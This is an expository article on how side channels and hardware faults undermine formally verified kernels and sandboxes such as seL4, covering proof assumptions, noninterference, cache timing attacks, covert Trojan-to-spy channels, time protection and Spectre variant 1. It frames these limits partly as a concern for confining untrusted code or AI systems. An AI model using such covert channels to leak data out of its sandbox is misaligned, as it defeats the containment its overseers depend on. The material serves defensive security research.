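# Side-channel and hardware attacks on formally verified software and sandboxes

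## What a software proof covers and what it assumes about the machine

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended. Practitioners write the intended behaviour as a specification in a formal logic, describe the program's meaning in the same logic, and prove that the program meets the specification. Software called a proof assistant checks every step. A finished proof rules out whole classes of programming error, which testing cannot do, and such proofs now exist for compilers, cryptographic code and operating-system kernels.

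The theorem concerns a model of the computer, and real computers have properties that the model leaves out. Every calculation takes a measurable time. Processors start some work early, based on a guess, and discard it if the guess was wrong. Memory chips sometimes lose or flip a stored bit. An attacker who measures the timing of a verified program may work out a secret from it. Timing is therefore a side channel, an unintended effect from which an observer can infer information the program never output. An attacker who can make memory change its contents can corrupt a program that has no bug in it. The proof remains valid in both cases. Anyone who wants to use verified software to confine untrusted code or an AI system therefore needs to know exactly what the theorems state and what they leave out.

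### The machine and its barriers

Programmers and proof engineers rely on the instruction set architecture (ISA), the documented interface of a processor. It defines the registers (small storage slots inside the processor), the memory, and what each instruction does to them, but not how long anything takes. The microarchitecture is the hardware that implements this interface, and most of its parts exist to save time.

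One of these parts is the cache, a small, fast memory near the processor that holds copies of recently used data. The processor uses it because main memory is comparatively slow. Data moves in and out of the cache in blocks called cache lines, commonly 64 bytes long, and a read finishes much sooner if its line is in the cache than if it has to go to main memory. Another part, the branch predictor, lets the processor keep working when a program reaches a conditional jump before the data that decides it has arrived. It predicts the jump's direction from earlier jumps, and the processor continues in that direction.

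Caches and predictors retain traces of whatever ran last. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that if an operating system ignores the caches when it switches from one program to another, the first program's accesses to its own memory change how long the second takes to run, even if the two programs share no memory.

The barriers between programs are mostly software. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode. It gives each running program, or process, its own view of memory, in which other processes' data has no address. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system, and a hypervisor is software that hosts virtual machines and keeps them apart. A sandbox is any mechanism that confines untrusted code. Some sandboxes inspect the code before it runs and reject it if it might go out of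 bounds. Some compile it so that every memory access lands in a fixed region. Others put it in a separate process or virtual machine and rely on the kernel or hypervisor to confine it. With all of these methods, the code on both sides of the barrier usually shares a processor.

### From specification to binary

seL4 has the best-documented proofs of any kernel. It is a microkernel, which keeps only the few functions that need privileged mode and runs everything else, including device drivers and file systems, as ordinary processes. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. This small size made a proof feasible. NIO, a Chinese carmaker, ships seL4 in production cars.

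Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved functional correctness for 8,700 lines of C, meaning that the code does what its specification describes and nothing else. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification sets out in logical terms what each system call does. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code itself is the last, translated into the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Each description is a state machine, and the theorem is that the C machine refines the abstract one. For every starting state s and every sequence of events e,

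behaviours(C, s, e) ⊆ behaviours(A, s, e)

where C is the C code and A the abstract specification. Anything the code can do, the specification already allows.

The proof defines a relation between states of the concrete machine and states of the abstract one. It then shows that whenever the concrete machine takes a step from a related pair of states, the abstract machine has a matching step that leads to another related pair. Repeating the argument covers runs of any length. The model represents user programs as arbitrary changes to whatever memory a user may write, so the theorem also covers buggy and malicious programs. It follows that the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always returns from a system call, as long as the assumptions hold.

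The specification might still have bugs. Klein and colleagues concede that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but reply that the specification is a third as long as the code and much easier to reason about. According to Sison, nobody has yet proved that the abstract specification meets the system call descriptions in seL4's reference manual, though proofs for some cases are nearly complete.

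Processors run compiled binaries, so a proof about C code assumes that the compiler is correct. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) cites a testing campaign that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 compilers. Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the need to trust the compiler by checking its output. Their tools convert the C program and the compiled binary into the same simple language of control-flow graphs, and automatic solvers then prove, function by function, that the binary refines the C. The result covers the 11,736 instructions that an ordinary compiler, gcc 4.5.1, produced at its first optimisation level. The kernel runs 15 to 20% slower at that level than at the usual one. Heiser announced the same result for RISC-V, an open instruction set, in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021).

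Sewell and colleagues used a formal model of the Arm ISA from the University of Cambridge to define what the binary does, and their proof goes no lower than that model. The Cambridge project began in 2000 with a proof that one Arm processor design implemented an early version of the instruction set. There is no such proof that modern chips implement the later model used in the seL4 work, but its developers tested it extensively against real hardware, which is good evidence that it is accurate.

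### Noninterference

A kernel can return every correct result and still give secrets away, so confidentiality needs a theorem of its own. The usual one is noninterference, the property that what a low-privilege observer sees does not depend on secrets. Write s ≈ t for two starting states that agree on all public data and may differ in their secrets, and obs(P, s) for everything the observer sees when program P runs from s. P satisfies noninterference if, for all s and t,

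s ≈ t ⟹ obs(P, s) = obs(P, t)

If the observations are equal whichever secret the machine holds, they carry no information about it.

The proof for seL4 uses a more elaborate version. In *seL4*, their 2013 information-flow paper, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues divide the system into partitions, with a policy that fixes which partition may send information to which. For any partition p and any number of steps n, if two reachable states agree on the scheduler's data, on p itself and on every partition that the policy lets influence p during those n steps, then the contents of p are the same after n steps from each state. They proved this for the abstract specification (Theorem 1) and carried it over to the C code (Theorem 2) using the 2009 refinement proof.

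The threat model assumes that all user code is malicious and colludes, and that the attacker has the source code and configuration of the entire system, can run any instructions and can attempt any kernel call. The theorem also assumes a single processor with trusted hardware, a fixed schedule that rotates between partitions, all interrupts disabled except the timer's, and communication channels that cannot be deleted once the system is running.

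The need for those last conditions emerged during the proof. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears (a capability is an unforgeable token of access), so the outcome of a deletion in one partition can depend on what another partition holds. Murray and colleagues write that even people who had worked on the kernel for years had not known this. To rule out leaks through stored data, they also had to remove choices that the specification left open. Where a specification permits two visible outcomes, code can use a secret to choose between them and still refine the specification. This work took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

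### What counts as an observation

Everything in the formula turns on obs. Take a function whose input is one secret bit:

```
f(secret):                     // secret is 0 or 1
    x := table[64 * secret]    // reads cache line A or cache line B
    return 0
```

The table is 128 bytes long, starts at address T on a cache-line boundary and lies within a single 4,096-byte page of memory. The function f reads cache line A if the secret bit is 0 and line B if it is 1, then ignores the value it read and returns 0. Two runs that differ only in the secret bit therefore read different cache lines, but both meet the specification "f returns 0".

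| What the observer sees | secret = 0 | secret = 1 | Noninterference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return value | 0 | 0 | holds |
| Return value and each address read | 0, T | 0, T + 64 | fails |
| Return value and the page of each address read | 0, page of T | 0, page of T | holds |

The code is the same in all three rows. A proof that uses the first definition of obs is valid, but an attacker on the same machine may still recover the bit. For example, an attacker who can also read the table f reads can empty both lines from the cache, wait for f to run, and time a read from each. The faster read is from the line f touched, which reveals the bit.

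Reading both lines every time would fix the function under all three definitions. This is the idea behind constant-time code, in which neither branches nor memory addresses depend on secrets. But a proof that the compiler preserves return values doesn't guarantee that the fix survives compilation. An optimising compiler could delete one of the reads because it doesn't affect the return value, and the binary would still return 0.

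The seL4 proof models what a partition can observe as the values in the registers and memory it may read. It represents time only as a count of timer interrupts and does not represent which cache lines a partition has touched. Murray and colleagues state that timing channels through shared caches "certainly exist" in the kernel they verified.

Defining obs to include the time on a real clock is difficult because the ISA does not specify timing. Proving that two runs take equally long would require a model of the caches and predictors in the actual chip, which manufacturers generally do not publish. Sison reports, for instance, that one software method of clearing caches was infeasible to verify without an accurate model of how each cache chooses which line to replace. Existing research takes two approaches to this problem: time protection, in which the kernel partitions or resets the shared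 hardware state, and leakage contracts, in which the processor's specification sets out what the processor may reveal.

The model can also omit stored state. Murray and colleagues imagine a port of seL4 to a chip with extra registers that the kernel never reads and mistakenly fails to clear between partitions. One partition could use those registers to pass data to the next. The proof might still succeed, because registers missing from the model cannot appear in obs.

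### The published assumptions

The seL4 Foundation, the body that looks after the kernel, publishes the conditions on which its theorems rest. The list in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* comes to this:

- Assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct. It handles entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
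- The kernel manages the caches and the translation lookaside buffer (a cache for address translations) correctly, and this management has no effect on the kernel's behaviour.
- Boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel loaded in a consistent starting state.
- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel itself runs. The developers proved the conditions they thought this requires, but the proof assistant does not force that list of conditions to be complete.
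- No device except the processor and its memory-management unit accesses memory directly, or else the devices that do so behave.
- For the confidentiality proof only, the hardware model captures every channel through which information can flow.

The Foundation writes of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." It explains that the confidentiality proof covers all storage channels in the kernel "but does not cover timing channels".

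The assumption about devices matters because network cards, disks and GPUs normally read and write main memory directly, so a misbehaving device could overwrite the kernel. An IOMMU, which limits the parts of memory a device can reach, offers a defence, and Heiser describes seL4-based systems that use one. However, the proofs do not cover the IOMMU or start-up in any configuration listed in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*.

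What has been proved about seL4 also depends on the chip. One 32-bit Arm board has the full set of proofs, down to the binary. For 64-bit Arm, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the confidentiality proof is now complete, after functional correctness and integrity (the property that no program changes data without authorisation). On x86-64, the Intel and AMD architecture common in servers, the Foundation lists only functional correctness, and that proof excludes the optimised code path for frequent calls. Verification therefore gives little assurance that an ordinary server running seL4 will keep secrets confidential. According to Heiser, all these proofs cover a single processor core, and a multi-core version is in progress.

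The defect record of the seL4 kernel gives some indication of how often the assumptions fail in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* claims no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009. The developers are reporting on their own product, but a single counterexample would disprove the claim. The document also reports small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out, even in verified configurations.

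Two recent examples come from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough authority could crash the kernel by asking it to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. This did not contradict the proof that the kernel never crashes, because the proof assumes that cache maintenance works correctly. The kernel also failed to save and restore the PAR_EL1 register properly when it switched between threads, so one thread could overwrite another's value. This second flaw is close to what Murray and colleagues had imagined 13 years earlier. Both flaws affected verified configurations. For the following release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover, and the Foundation thanks Anthropic, the AI company, for reporting some of the problems they fixed.

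### Leaks and faults

Those two flaws were software mistakes that a larger proof could in principle have caught. A proof's model of the hardware can also differ from the real machine in two ways.

In a leak, the machine computes the same values as the model but also reveals something that obs leaves out. Examples include cache timing and the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which exploit speculative execution. Leaks don't affect functional correctness or integrity, so the seL4 Foundation attaches its side-channel assumption only to the confidentiality proof. That proof still holds for the channels it models.

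In a fault, the machine departs from the model, for example when a bit of memory flips or an instruction produces the wrong result. The theorem about the kernel's behaviour applies only if the hardware behaves as modelled, so after a fault it no longer guarantees confidentiality, integrity or freedom from crashes. The Foundation gives the example of a cosmic ray that changes memory at random. Heiser adds overclocking and Rowhammer, in which repeated access to neighbouring rows of memory flips bits in a row, and says "all bets are off" in such cases.

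Leaks and faults also have different remedies. One can address a leak by enlarging obs and proving the theorem again, given enough information about the hardware. For faults, one can make the model assume less about the machine. Klein and colleagues did this where they could, by letting the functions that control devices change their own part of the machine state almost arbitrarily. But if any bit of kernel memory might change at any moment, hardly any theorem about the kernel would still hold, so protection against faults has to come mainly from hardware that prevents, detects or corrects them.

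In an actual attack, a breach of confidentiality can lead to a breach of integrity, and vice versa. An attacker with a leaked password can log in and change data while every integrity theorem still holds. A flipped bit in a process's page tables, which determine what memory it can access, can expose another process's secrets without any timing measurement.

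## Timing leaks through shared caches, and the effort to prove seL4 free of them

In the previous section, the attacker learned function f's secret bit because it could read the same table as f, but an attacker doesn't need that access. Caches are small and programs share them, so when one program loads a line, it often displaces another program's line, and the owner of the displaced line can measure the delay when reloading it. Researchers at UNSW Sydney and their collaborators, several of them developers of seL4, have measured how much information leaks this way between programs that the kernel otherwise isolates. They have also built defences into an experimental version of seL4 and are trying to prove that the defences work.

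### How a cache access becomes a bit

A cache consists of sets that each hold a fixed number of lines. Part of a line's address determines which set it goes in. When that set is full, loading another line into it evicts one already there. For example, the first-level data cache of Intel's Haswell processors has 64 sets of eight lines each.

The attack known as Prime+Probe exploits eviction. Lines A and B of the table that f reads are neighbours in memory, so they belong to different sets. An attacker whose program takes turns with f on one processor core can find the secret in three steps:

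1. The attacker's program fills both sets with its own data (prime).
2. f runs and loads line A or line B, which evicts one of the attacker's lines from that set.
3. The attacker's program reads its data again and times each set (probe). The set that f used takes longer, because one of its lines is no longer there.

If set A is slow, the secret is 0, and if set B is slow, it is 1. The attacker never accesses f's table, and the kernel's memory protection works as specified throughout.

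In Flush+Reload, described in the previous section, the attacker flushes a line from the cache, lets the victim run, and then times a read of that line. A fast read means that the victim used it. The attack can identify a single cache line, whereas Prime+Probe can only identify a cache set, but it needs memory that both programs can read, such as a shared library. Not sharing memory prevents the attack. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Time Protection* that they knew of no public cloud provider that let different customers' virtual machines share identical pages.

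In both attacks the victim leaks by accident. The same hardware also serves as a covert channel, in which a program that holds a secret (a Trojan) deliberately signals to a second program (a spy) that is free to communicate with the outside world. In a simple scheme, the Trojan sends the number s by filling s cache sets, and the spy times one pass over the whole cache. If the Trojan displaces one of the spy's lines in each set, the pass takes longer by

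s × (t_miss − t_hit)

where t_hit is the time to read a line that is in the cache and t_miss the time to read one that is not. A cooperating sender can use the hardware better than an unwitting victim, so the capacity of a covert channel is an upper limit for side channels through the same hardware. For this reason most of the measurements on seL4 are of covert channels.

Ge and colleagues reproduced an attack in which a spy program recovers a key from GnuPG 1.4.13, a widely used encryption program, while running on a different core of the same Haswell processor. GnuPG decrypted a file repeatedly, using an algorithm that squares a number for each bit of the key and does an extra multiplication when the bit is 1. The spy watched one set of the cache that the cores share and could see each squaring. Because the extra multiplication delays the next squaring, the spy could read off the key by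 treating long gaps as 1s and short gaps as 0s.

### Reading a cache without a clock

All of these attacks need a way to measure time, but *Cache Storage Channels* (Guanciale, Nemati and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can learn the state of a cache from stored values alone. On the Arm processors in the study, system software can give the same physical memory two virtual addresses, or aliases, one cached and the other uncached. Accesses through the uncached alias go straight to main memory, so the two aliases can return different values for the same location.

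The attacker first stores a 0 and reads it through the cached alias, so the cache holds a 0. The attacker then writes a 1 through the uncached alias, which changes main memory but not the cache. After the victim has run, the attacker reads the cached alias again and gets a 0 if the line is still in the cache, or a 1 if the victim evicted it. This is much less noisy than measuring time, and taking clocks away from untrusted programs does not prevent the attack. Guanciale and colleagues used it to recover a 128-bit AES key on a Raspberry Pi 2 from an encryption service running in TrustZone, the protected mode of Arm processors.

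They also broke the integrity of a hypervisor that its developers had verified against a model without caches. A hypervisor must check a guest system's proposed page tables before the processor uses them. With mismatched aliases, an attacker can leave a harmless value in the cache and a malicious one in main memory. The hypervisor approves the cached value, but once that line leaves the cache, the processor uses the malicious one. In the previous section's terms, this is a fault as well as a leak, so the proof did not protect integrity either.

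A hypervisor can defend itself by giving guests only cached access to memory that may hold page tables, or by evicting the relevant cache lines before each check so that the cache and main memory agree. Guanciale and colleagues proposed a method for proving, on the trusted software's binary code, that such countermeasures work. The method is to add caches to the model and show that, with the countermeasure in place, the software reads the same values as it would on a machine without caches, so the older proof applies again. seL4's proofs assume correct cache management, so someone must ensure on every new platform that mismatched aliases can't arise.

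### How much leaks on seL4

seL4 is a convenient kernel for measuring timing channels. Its confidentiality proof already excludes channels through the stored data that the kernel handles, so whatever still gets through must come from timing or from state that the kernel doesn't know about. Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *The Last Mile*, collected some 2,000 hours of observations on seL4 over several generations of processor. They found that defences which had been highly effective a few generations earlier worked less well on newer chips.

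Later studies adopted their method. The Trojan sends a random sequence of symbols and the spy records a time for each one. From the pairs of symbol s and time t, the researchers estimate the mutual information

M = Σ p(s, t) log₂ [ p(s, t) / (p(s) p(t)) ]

which is the average number of bits the spy learns per symbol. If s and t are independent, M is zero. Any finite sample gives a small positive value even without a channel, so the researchers also shuffle the recorded times at random among the symbols, many times over, and calculate how large M can get by chance. They count a channel as present only if M exceeds this noise bound. The study from 2016 reports capacity, the largest value of M over all ways of choosing the symbols, and later ones report M for equally likely symbols, so the figures are close in meaning but not strictly comparable.

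In *Your Processor Leaks Information*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2016) tested three Intel and three Arm processors from 2012 to 2015. Without any defence, the first-level data cache leaked between 2.8 and 5.0 bits per symbol on the five processors where they measured it. Using every documented means of flushing or disabling the hardware reduced this leak to between 0.04 and 0.43 bits, but no channel on any of the six processors fell below its noise bound.

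The defences hardly reduced some channels. Processors record the outcomes of recent branches in a branch history buffer, which a Trojan can use to send one bit at a time. On the Intel chips, this channel carried its full 1.0 bit per symbol with or without the defences, because Intel provided no way to clear the buffer. On one older Arm chip, the Cortex-A9, the operating system could turn branch prediction off, and the channel dropped to 0.009 bits, just above the noise bound of 0.008.

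Rates in bits per second depend on how often the two programs take turns. With one-millisecond time slices, the Trojan can send 500 symbols a second, so the Cortex-A9's instruction cache, at 4.0 bits per symbol, carried 2,000 bits per second. Flushing the caches left at least 0.3 bits per symbol, or 150 bits per second. Ge and colleagues point out that this is enough to leak a typical RSA key in less than half a minute.

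Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018), in *No Security Without Time Protection*, repeated the tests on four of these processor designs, three from Intel and one from Arm. The branch-history channel remained after flushing on all four. Channels through the instruction cache remained on three, and channels through the branch target buffer, which stores the destinations of recent jumps, remained on two.

Around that time Intel released microcode (low-level code that the processor runs) in response to the Spectre attacks. The first version removed most of the remaining channels, but Intel soon withdrew it because it caused problems at startup. A later version removed all the channels that Ge, Yarom and Heiser had found. Even with the later version, closing the channels required flushing the entire cache hierarchy. This took up to 12 milliseconds on the oldest Intel chip, which is longer than many operating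 systems let a program run before switching to another.

### Time protection

Time protection in an operating system stops one program from changing how long another takes to run, just as memory protection stops it from changing what the other computes. Ge and colleagues built time protection into seL4 using three main mechanisms, each of which depends on hardware support.

Cache colouring divides the larger caches between security domains, which are groups of programs that the policy keeps apart. In these caches the physical address of a page determines which sets its contents can occupy, and pages that share the same sets have the same colour. A cache of size S whose sets hold w lines each, on a machine with pages of size P, has

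S / (w × P)

colours. If the kernel gives each domain pages of different colours, no domain can evict another's lines. The 256 KiB second-level cache on the Haswell chip has eight lines per set, which with 4 KiB pages makes eight colours. The 32 KiB first-level cache, also with eight lines per set, has only one, so colouring can't divide it.

The kernel needs colouring too. If only user programs are coloured, a Trojan can still signal through its choice of system calls, because different calls bring different parts of the kernel into the cache. On Haswell this channel carried 0.79 bits per symbol, or 395 bits per second. Ge and colleagues closed it by giving each domain its own copy of the kernel, held in that domain's memory.

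The second mechanism is flushing. First-level caches, branch predictors and address-translation buffers can't be coloured, so the kernel has to reset them whenever it switches domains. This requires instructions that clear all of this state without clearing the larger caches. Arm had instructions for most of it. On x86 the only cache-flushing instruction emptied every cache, so the kernel displaced the old contents by reading through a buffer as large as the first-level data cache and jumping through another as large as the instruction cache. Ge and colleagues call this workaround brittle because it relies on undocumented details of how the hardware chooses which line to evict.

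Flushing also creates a new channel. The processor must write modified lines back to memory before it clears a data cache, so a flush takes longer if the previous program modified more of them. On the Arm chip, a Trojan could send 1.4 bits per symbol this way. The kernel therefore pads the switch by waiting until a fixed time after the switch began, long enough for the worst case, before it starts the next domain. Padding requires a reliable figure for the worst case and a reliable way to wait. Sison notes that none of the x86 and Arm platforms Ge evaluated had hardware support for waiting until a set time, although waiting in software worked well in the measurements.

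A few smaller measures complete the design. For instance, each domain receives only its own interrupts, because a Trojan could otherwise set a device timer to go off during the spy's turn.

The results below for programs that take turns on one core are in millibits (thousandths of a bit) per symbol, with the noise bound in brackets.

| Hardware used for the channel | Haswell, unprotected | Haswell, protected | Arm Cortex-A9, unprotected | Arm Cortex-A9, protected |
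| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Address-translation buffer | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

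Two of the Haswell measurements taken with protection on exceed their noise bounds. The instruction-cache leak is negligible, but the second-level cache still leaked 50.5 millibits per symbol. At 500 symbols a second, that would be 25 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about ten seconds. Ge and colleagues attribute this leak to the data prefetcher, which loads lines that it predicts a program will need. With the prefetcher off, the leak fell to 6.4 millibits, still above the noise bound of 4.1. The Arm measurements are all consistent with no channel, but some of their noise bounds are high, so the tests could have missed a leak of 50 millibits through the branch history buffer.

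The protection added little overhead. A switch between domains took about 30 microseconds on both chips, up from less than 2, whereas flushing every cache would have taken 271 microseconds on Haswell and 414 on Arm. Most of the test programs ran less than 2% slower on Haswell when they had only part of the cache. On Arm the slowdown was mostly below 1%, though one program with a large working set ran 6.5% slower with half the cache.

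The design cannot separate simultaneous threads on one core because they share too much hardware, so they must belong to the same domain. Programs on different cores also compete for the memory bus, and ordinary hardware cannot divide the bus's bandwidth strictly enough. To confine a Trojan, the system must therefore never run it at the same time as a potential spy. Colouring did stop the GnuPG attack between two cores, but that attack relied on accidental leaks rather than a Trojan.

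### Hardware built for the purpose

Ge, Yarom and Heiser concluded that processors need a richer specification than today's ISA. It would guarantee that the operating system can partition or reset every piece of shared microarchitectural state, and give a worst-case time for each reset. Open-source RISC-V processor designs allowed researchers to build hardware of this kind. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues added an instruction called fence.t to the CVA6, a relatively simple RISC-V core developed at ETH Zürich.

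They first tried a defence that needs only existing instructions, in which the kernel fills the data cache with its own data. This reduced the data-cache channel only from 1,629 to 1,165 millibits. CVA6 chooses which line to evict more or less at random. If the choice were perfectly random, a line left by the Trojan in a set of eight would survive eight new loads with probability (7/8)⁸, or about one in three.

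The first version of fence.t cleared the components that timing attacks normally target, such as the caches and branch predictors. A leak of 10.7 millibits remained, against a noise bound of 1.6 millibits. Wistoff and colleagues traced it to small components that no attack had targeted, including the pseudo-random number generator that selects cache lines for eviction and the circuits that decide which unit may use the cache next. The second version cleared these as well. Occasionally a larger leak appeared, because the reset signal reached components at different times and information could pass from one that still held old state to one already reset.

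In the third version, they cleared everything in the core except the registers and other state that the ISA requires a program to keep, instead of listing the state to clear. This brought the data-cache leak within the noise bound, and they report that it closed every channel they tested. One of the ten results, for the instruction cache in one configuration, was 13.5 millibits against a bound of 13.4, but with ten tests at 95% confidence, such an excess is quite likely by chance.

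fence.t also does the padding, which turned out to be essential. Without it, the time taken by a switch revealed 7.3 of a possible 8 bits per symbol, because the instruction has to write back every modified line. With padding the figure was 1.4 millibits, below the noise bound. The write-back takes up to about 18,600 cycles and the reset itself only 16.

At a clock speed of 1 GHz and 1,000 switches a second, the overhead is about 2.1%. It drops to about 0.3% if the data cache writes every change to the next level immediately, since it then has nothing to write back. The extra circuitry adds 0.13% to the core's area. These are good figures, but they come from a small core that executes instructions in order. The state that must survive the reset is harder to identify on larger cores that reorder instructions.

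fence.t handles the state inside a core. For the cache that cores share, the RISC-V platform Cheshire, which uses the CVA6, now has a dynamically partitionable last-level cache. Colouring gives the operating system a small, fixed number of equal parts. With the new cache it can choose partitions of different sizes and flush each one separately.

Separate flushing matters most when two domains are supposed to communicate. Suppose a policy lets S send data to T through shared memory but forbids any flow back. When T reads that memory, it can evict lines from the shared cache, and S can detect this by timing its own accesses. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) describes three workarounds for ordinary hardware. The kernel can copy the data between separate buffers, which closes the channel but adds roughly 19 to 34% overhead per page. It can reserve cache colours for shared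 memory, which is wasteful when a typical Arm board has only 16. It can also use a form of prefetching that tries to displace the shared lines by loading others, but this still leaks once the buffer is larger than a cache set can hold. Sison's group has now moved to the partitionable cache and is adding padding to its flush operation. Sison gives no figures yet for the overhead of this approach.

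### What has been proved

The previous section explained that the seL4 proofs leave out real time because the ISA doesn't specify it. Time protection offers a way round the problem, since a proof can show that two runs take equally long without knowing how long that is. Suppose that the time a domain needs for its next step is

time = g(own data, own cache partition, on-core state)

for some unknown function g. If two runs agree on all three inputs, they take the same time, whatever g is. The proof then has to show that other domains cannot affect these inputs and that each domain starts at a fixed time. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, the project page of the UNSW group, describes the aim as verifying time protection as a functional-correctness property "without explicit reasoning about time".

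The argument works only if g has no other inputs. The random-number generator in CVA6 was one such input, so a proof that relied on the first version of fence.t would have had a false premise. PlanV, a company in Munich, is to verify the hardware implementation of fence.t for the project.

Sison, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, defined time protection in Isabelle/HOL and proved it for a generic model of an operating system. They needed a new definition because policies in the older seL4 proofs either allow one domain to influence another or forbid it entirely. Under the 2023 definition, a policy can allow domain A to write to domain B's memory but forbid it to affect B's part of the cache. A preprint from the same year, *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, describes how to link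 time protection to seL4's existing confidentiality proofs. Neither work proves that seL4's C code is free of timing channels. The project then ran out of money and stalled until January 2025, when Germany's Cyberagentur agreed to fund it.

To apply the theory to seL4, the researchers must show that the kernel, when it works for one domain, touches only memory that belongs to that domain. They first planned to add a running record of touched addresses to the abstract specification. Many existing proofs depend on a step of the kernel leaving the state unchanged, but the record, as part of the state, changed in more than 125 places. According to Sison, over 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired the first ones. The plan also required the C code to touch only addresses that the specification touches, but the C code touches others because it contains data structures that the specification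 leaves out.

The new plan gives each domain a fixed set of permitted addresses. The researchers want to prove that the kernel's references to its own objects never point outside this set, and then that this guarantees every access in the C code stays inside it too. As of September 2026, the proof for the abstract specification and the work to extend it to the C code were both in progress. This work is for a policy of total isolation on 64-bit RISC-V. Proofs for systems whose domains communicate are planned for later, and the hardware and kernel mechanisms for that case are also unfinished.

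The proofs rely on dedicated flush instructions because the software substitute, prefetching, has proved hard to verify. The specification of a flush instruction is simply that the state afterwards is the same whatever ran before. Prefetching achieves this only if every new load evicts an old line, which depends on the cache's replacement policy. A proof would therefore need the accurate cache models mentioned in the previous section, and Sison considers asking a manufacturer for these more intrusive than asking for a flush instruction.

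No verified seL4 with time protection exists yet, and the chips that could support one are research designs. Trustworthy Systems reports that a RISC-V task group is considering fence.t for the official instruction set. The x86 and Arm processors in these measurements date from 2015 or earlier, and newer ones may leak more or less, but Sison wrote in July 2026 that modern hardware still largely lacks at least some of the features that time protection needs.

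### Whether other kernels do better

Ge and colleagues say in their 2016 study that the results should not depend on the operating system, because they measure properties of the processor. This is right for most of the channels, so other kernels are exposed to them too. The measurements are no reason to choose Linux over seL4, which still has the advantage that its proofs exclude leaks through the kernel's stored data. Its design also makes time protection easier, because user programs supply the memory for most kernel data. Colouring the programs' memory therefore colours that data automatically, while colouring kernel data in other systems would take much more work.

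The channel through shared kernel code is an exception, because how much it leaks depends on the kernel's design as well as the hardware. The first version of time protection on seL4 would have leaked if its developers had coloured only user programs.

Comparing seL4 with other kernels doesn't help someone who needs to know whether an untrusted program can get a secret out at all. The alternative to seL4 is then usually a different hardware setup, such as separate machines, where a Trojan and a spy share no cache.

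How much this matters depends on the size of the secret. At 2,000 bits per second, leaking a 256-bit key takes about an eighth of a second, and leaking a gigabyte takes 46 days. These rates are far from the maximum, since Ge and colleagues chose a simple encoding and programs that took turns on one core. Other researchers have reached much higher rates between programs running at the same time.

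## Speculative execution: how correct code leaks data it never reads

The cache attacks described so far work only when the victim's own instructions use a secret to choose an address. Speculative execution can also leak secrets that the program never reads in a correct execution. After a wrong guess, a processor may run instructions that the program would not otherwise have reached, and these can read any data the program has permission to read. The processor then discards their results but leaves their traces in the cache. Researchers disclosed the first attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018.

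### Spectre variant 1: a correct bounds check

Suppose that a kernel contains the function below, and that any user program can call it with a number i of its choice.

```
g(i):
    if i < length:             // length is 16
        v := array[i]          // a public byte, 0 to 255
        w := table[64 * v]     // reads one of 256 cache lines
    return 0
```

The array holds 16 public bytes. A secret byte k lies in the kernel's memory, 1,000 bytes after the start of the array. The function checks i before using it, so it never reads k, and this can be proved for every value of i. Spectre variant 1, also called bounds check bypass, still recovers k.

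| Step | In the processor | In a model of the ISA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The attacker calls g many times with i below 16. The branch predictor comes to predict that the check will pass. | Ordinary calls that return 0. The model has no predictor. |
| Misprediction | The attacker makes sure that length is not in the cache and calls g(1000). While length is on its way from main memory, the processor continues as if the check had passed. | 1000 < 16 is false, so the function goes straight to its return. |
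| Transient read | The processor loads array[1000], which is k. | No read takes place. |
| Cache trace | The processor loads table[64 × k], which brings line k of the table into the cache. Then length arrives, and the processor discards v and w and returns 0. | g returns 0. Registers and memory hold what the specification requires. |
| Measurement | The attacker, having emptied the table from the cache beforehand, times a read from each of its 256 lines. The fast one is line k. | 256 reads, which return the same values whatever k is. |

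The right-hand column matches the specification throughout, so the proof about g still holds. Memory protection also works as intended, because the kernel has permission to read k. The measurement uses the Flush+Reload technique from the previous section. An attacker who can't read the table can use Prime+Probe instead.

Adding the address of every read to obs exposed the leak in the earlier function f, but this stricter definition doesn't expose the leak in g. Suppose g(1000) runs from two starting states that differ only in k. In the ISA model, neither run reads the array or the table, so the observations are equal, and g keeps k secret by the standard that constant-time programming uses. To expose the leak, a model has to include the instructions that the processor runs after a wrong guess.

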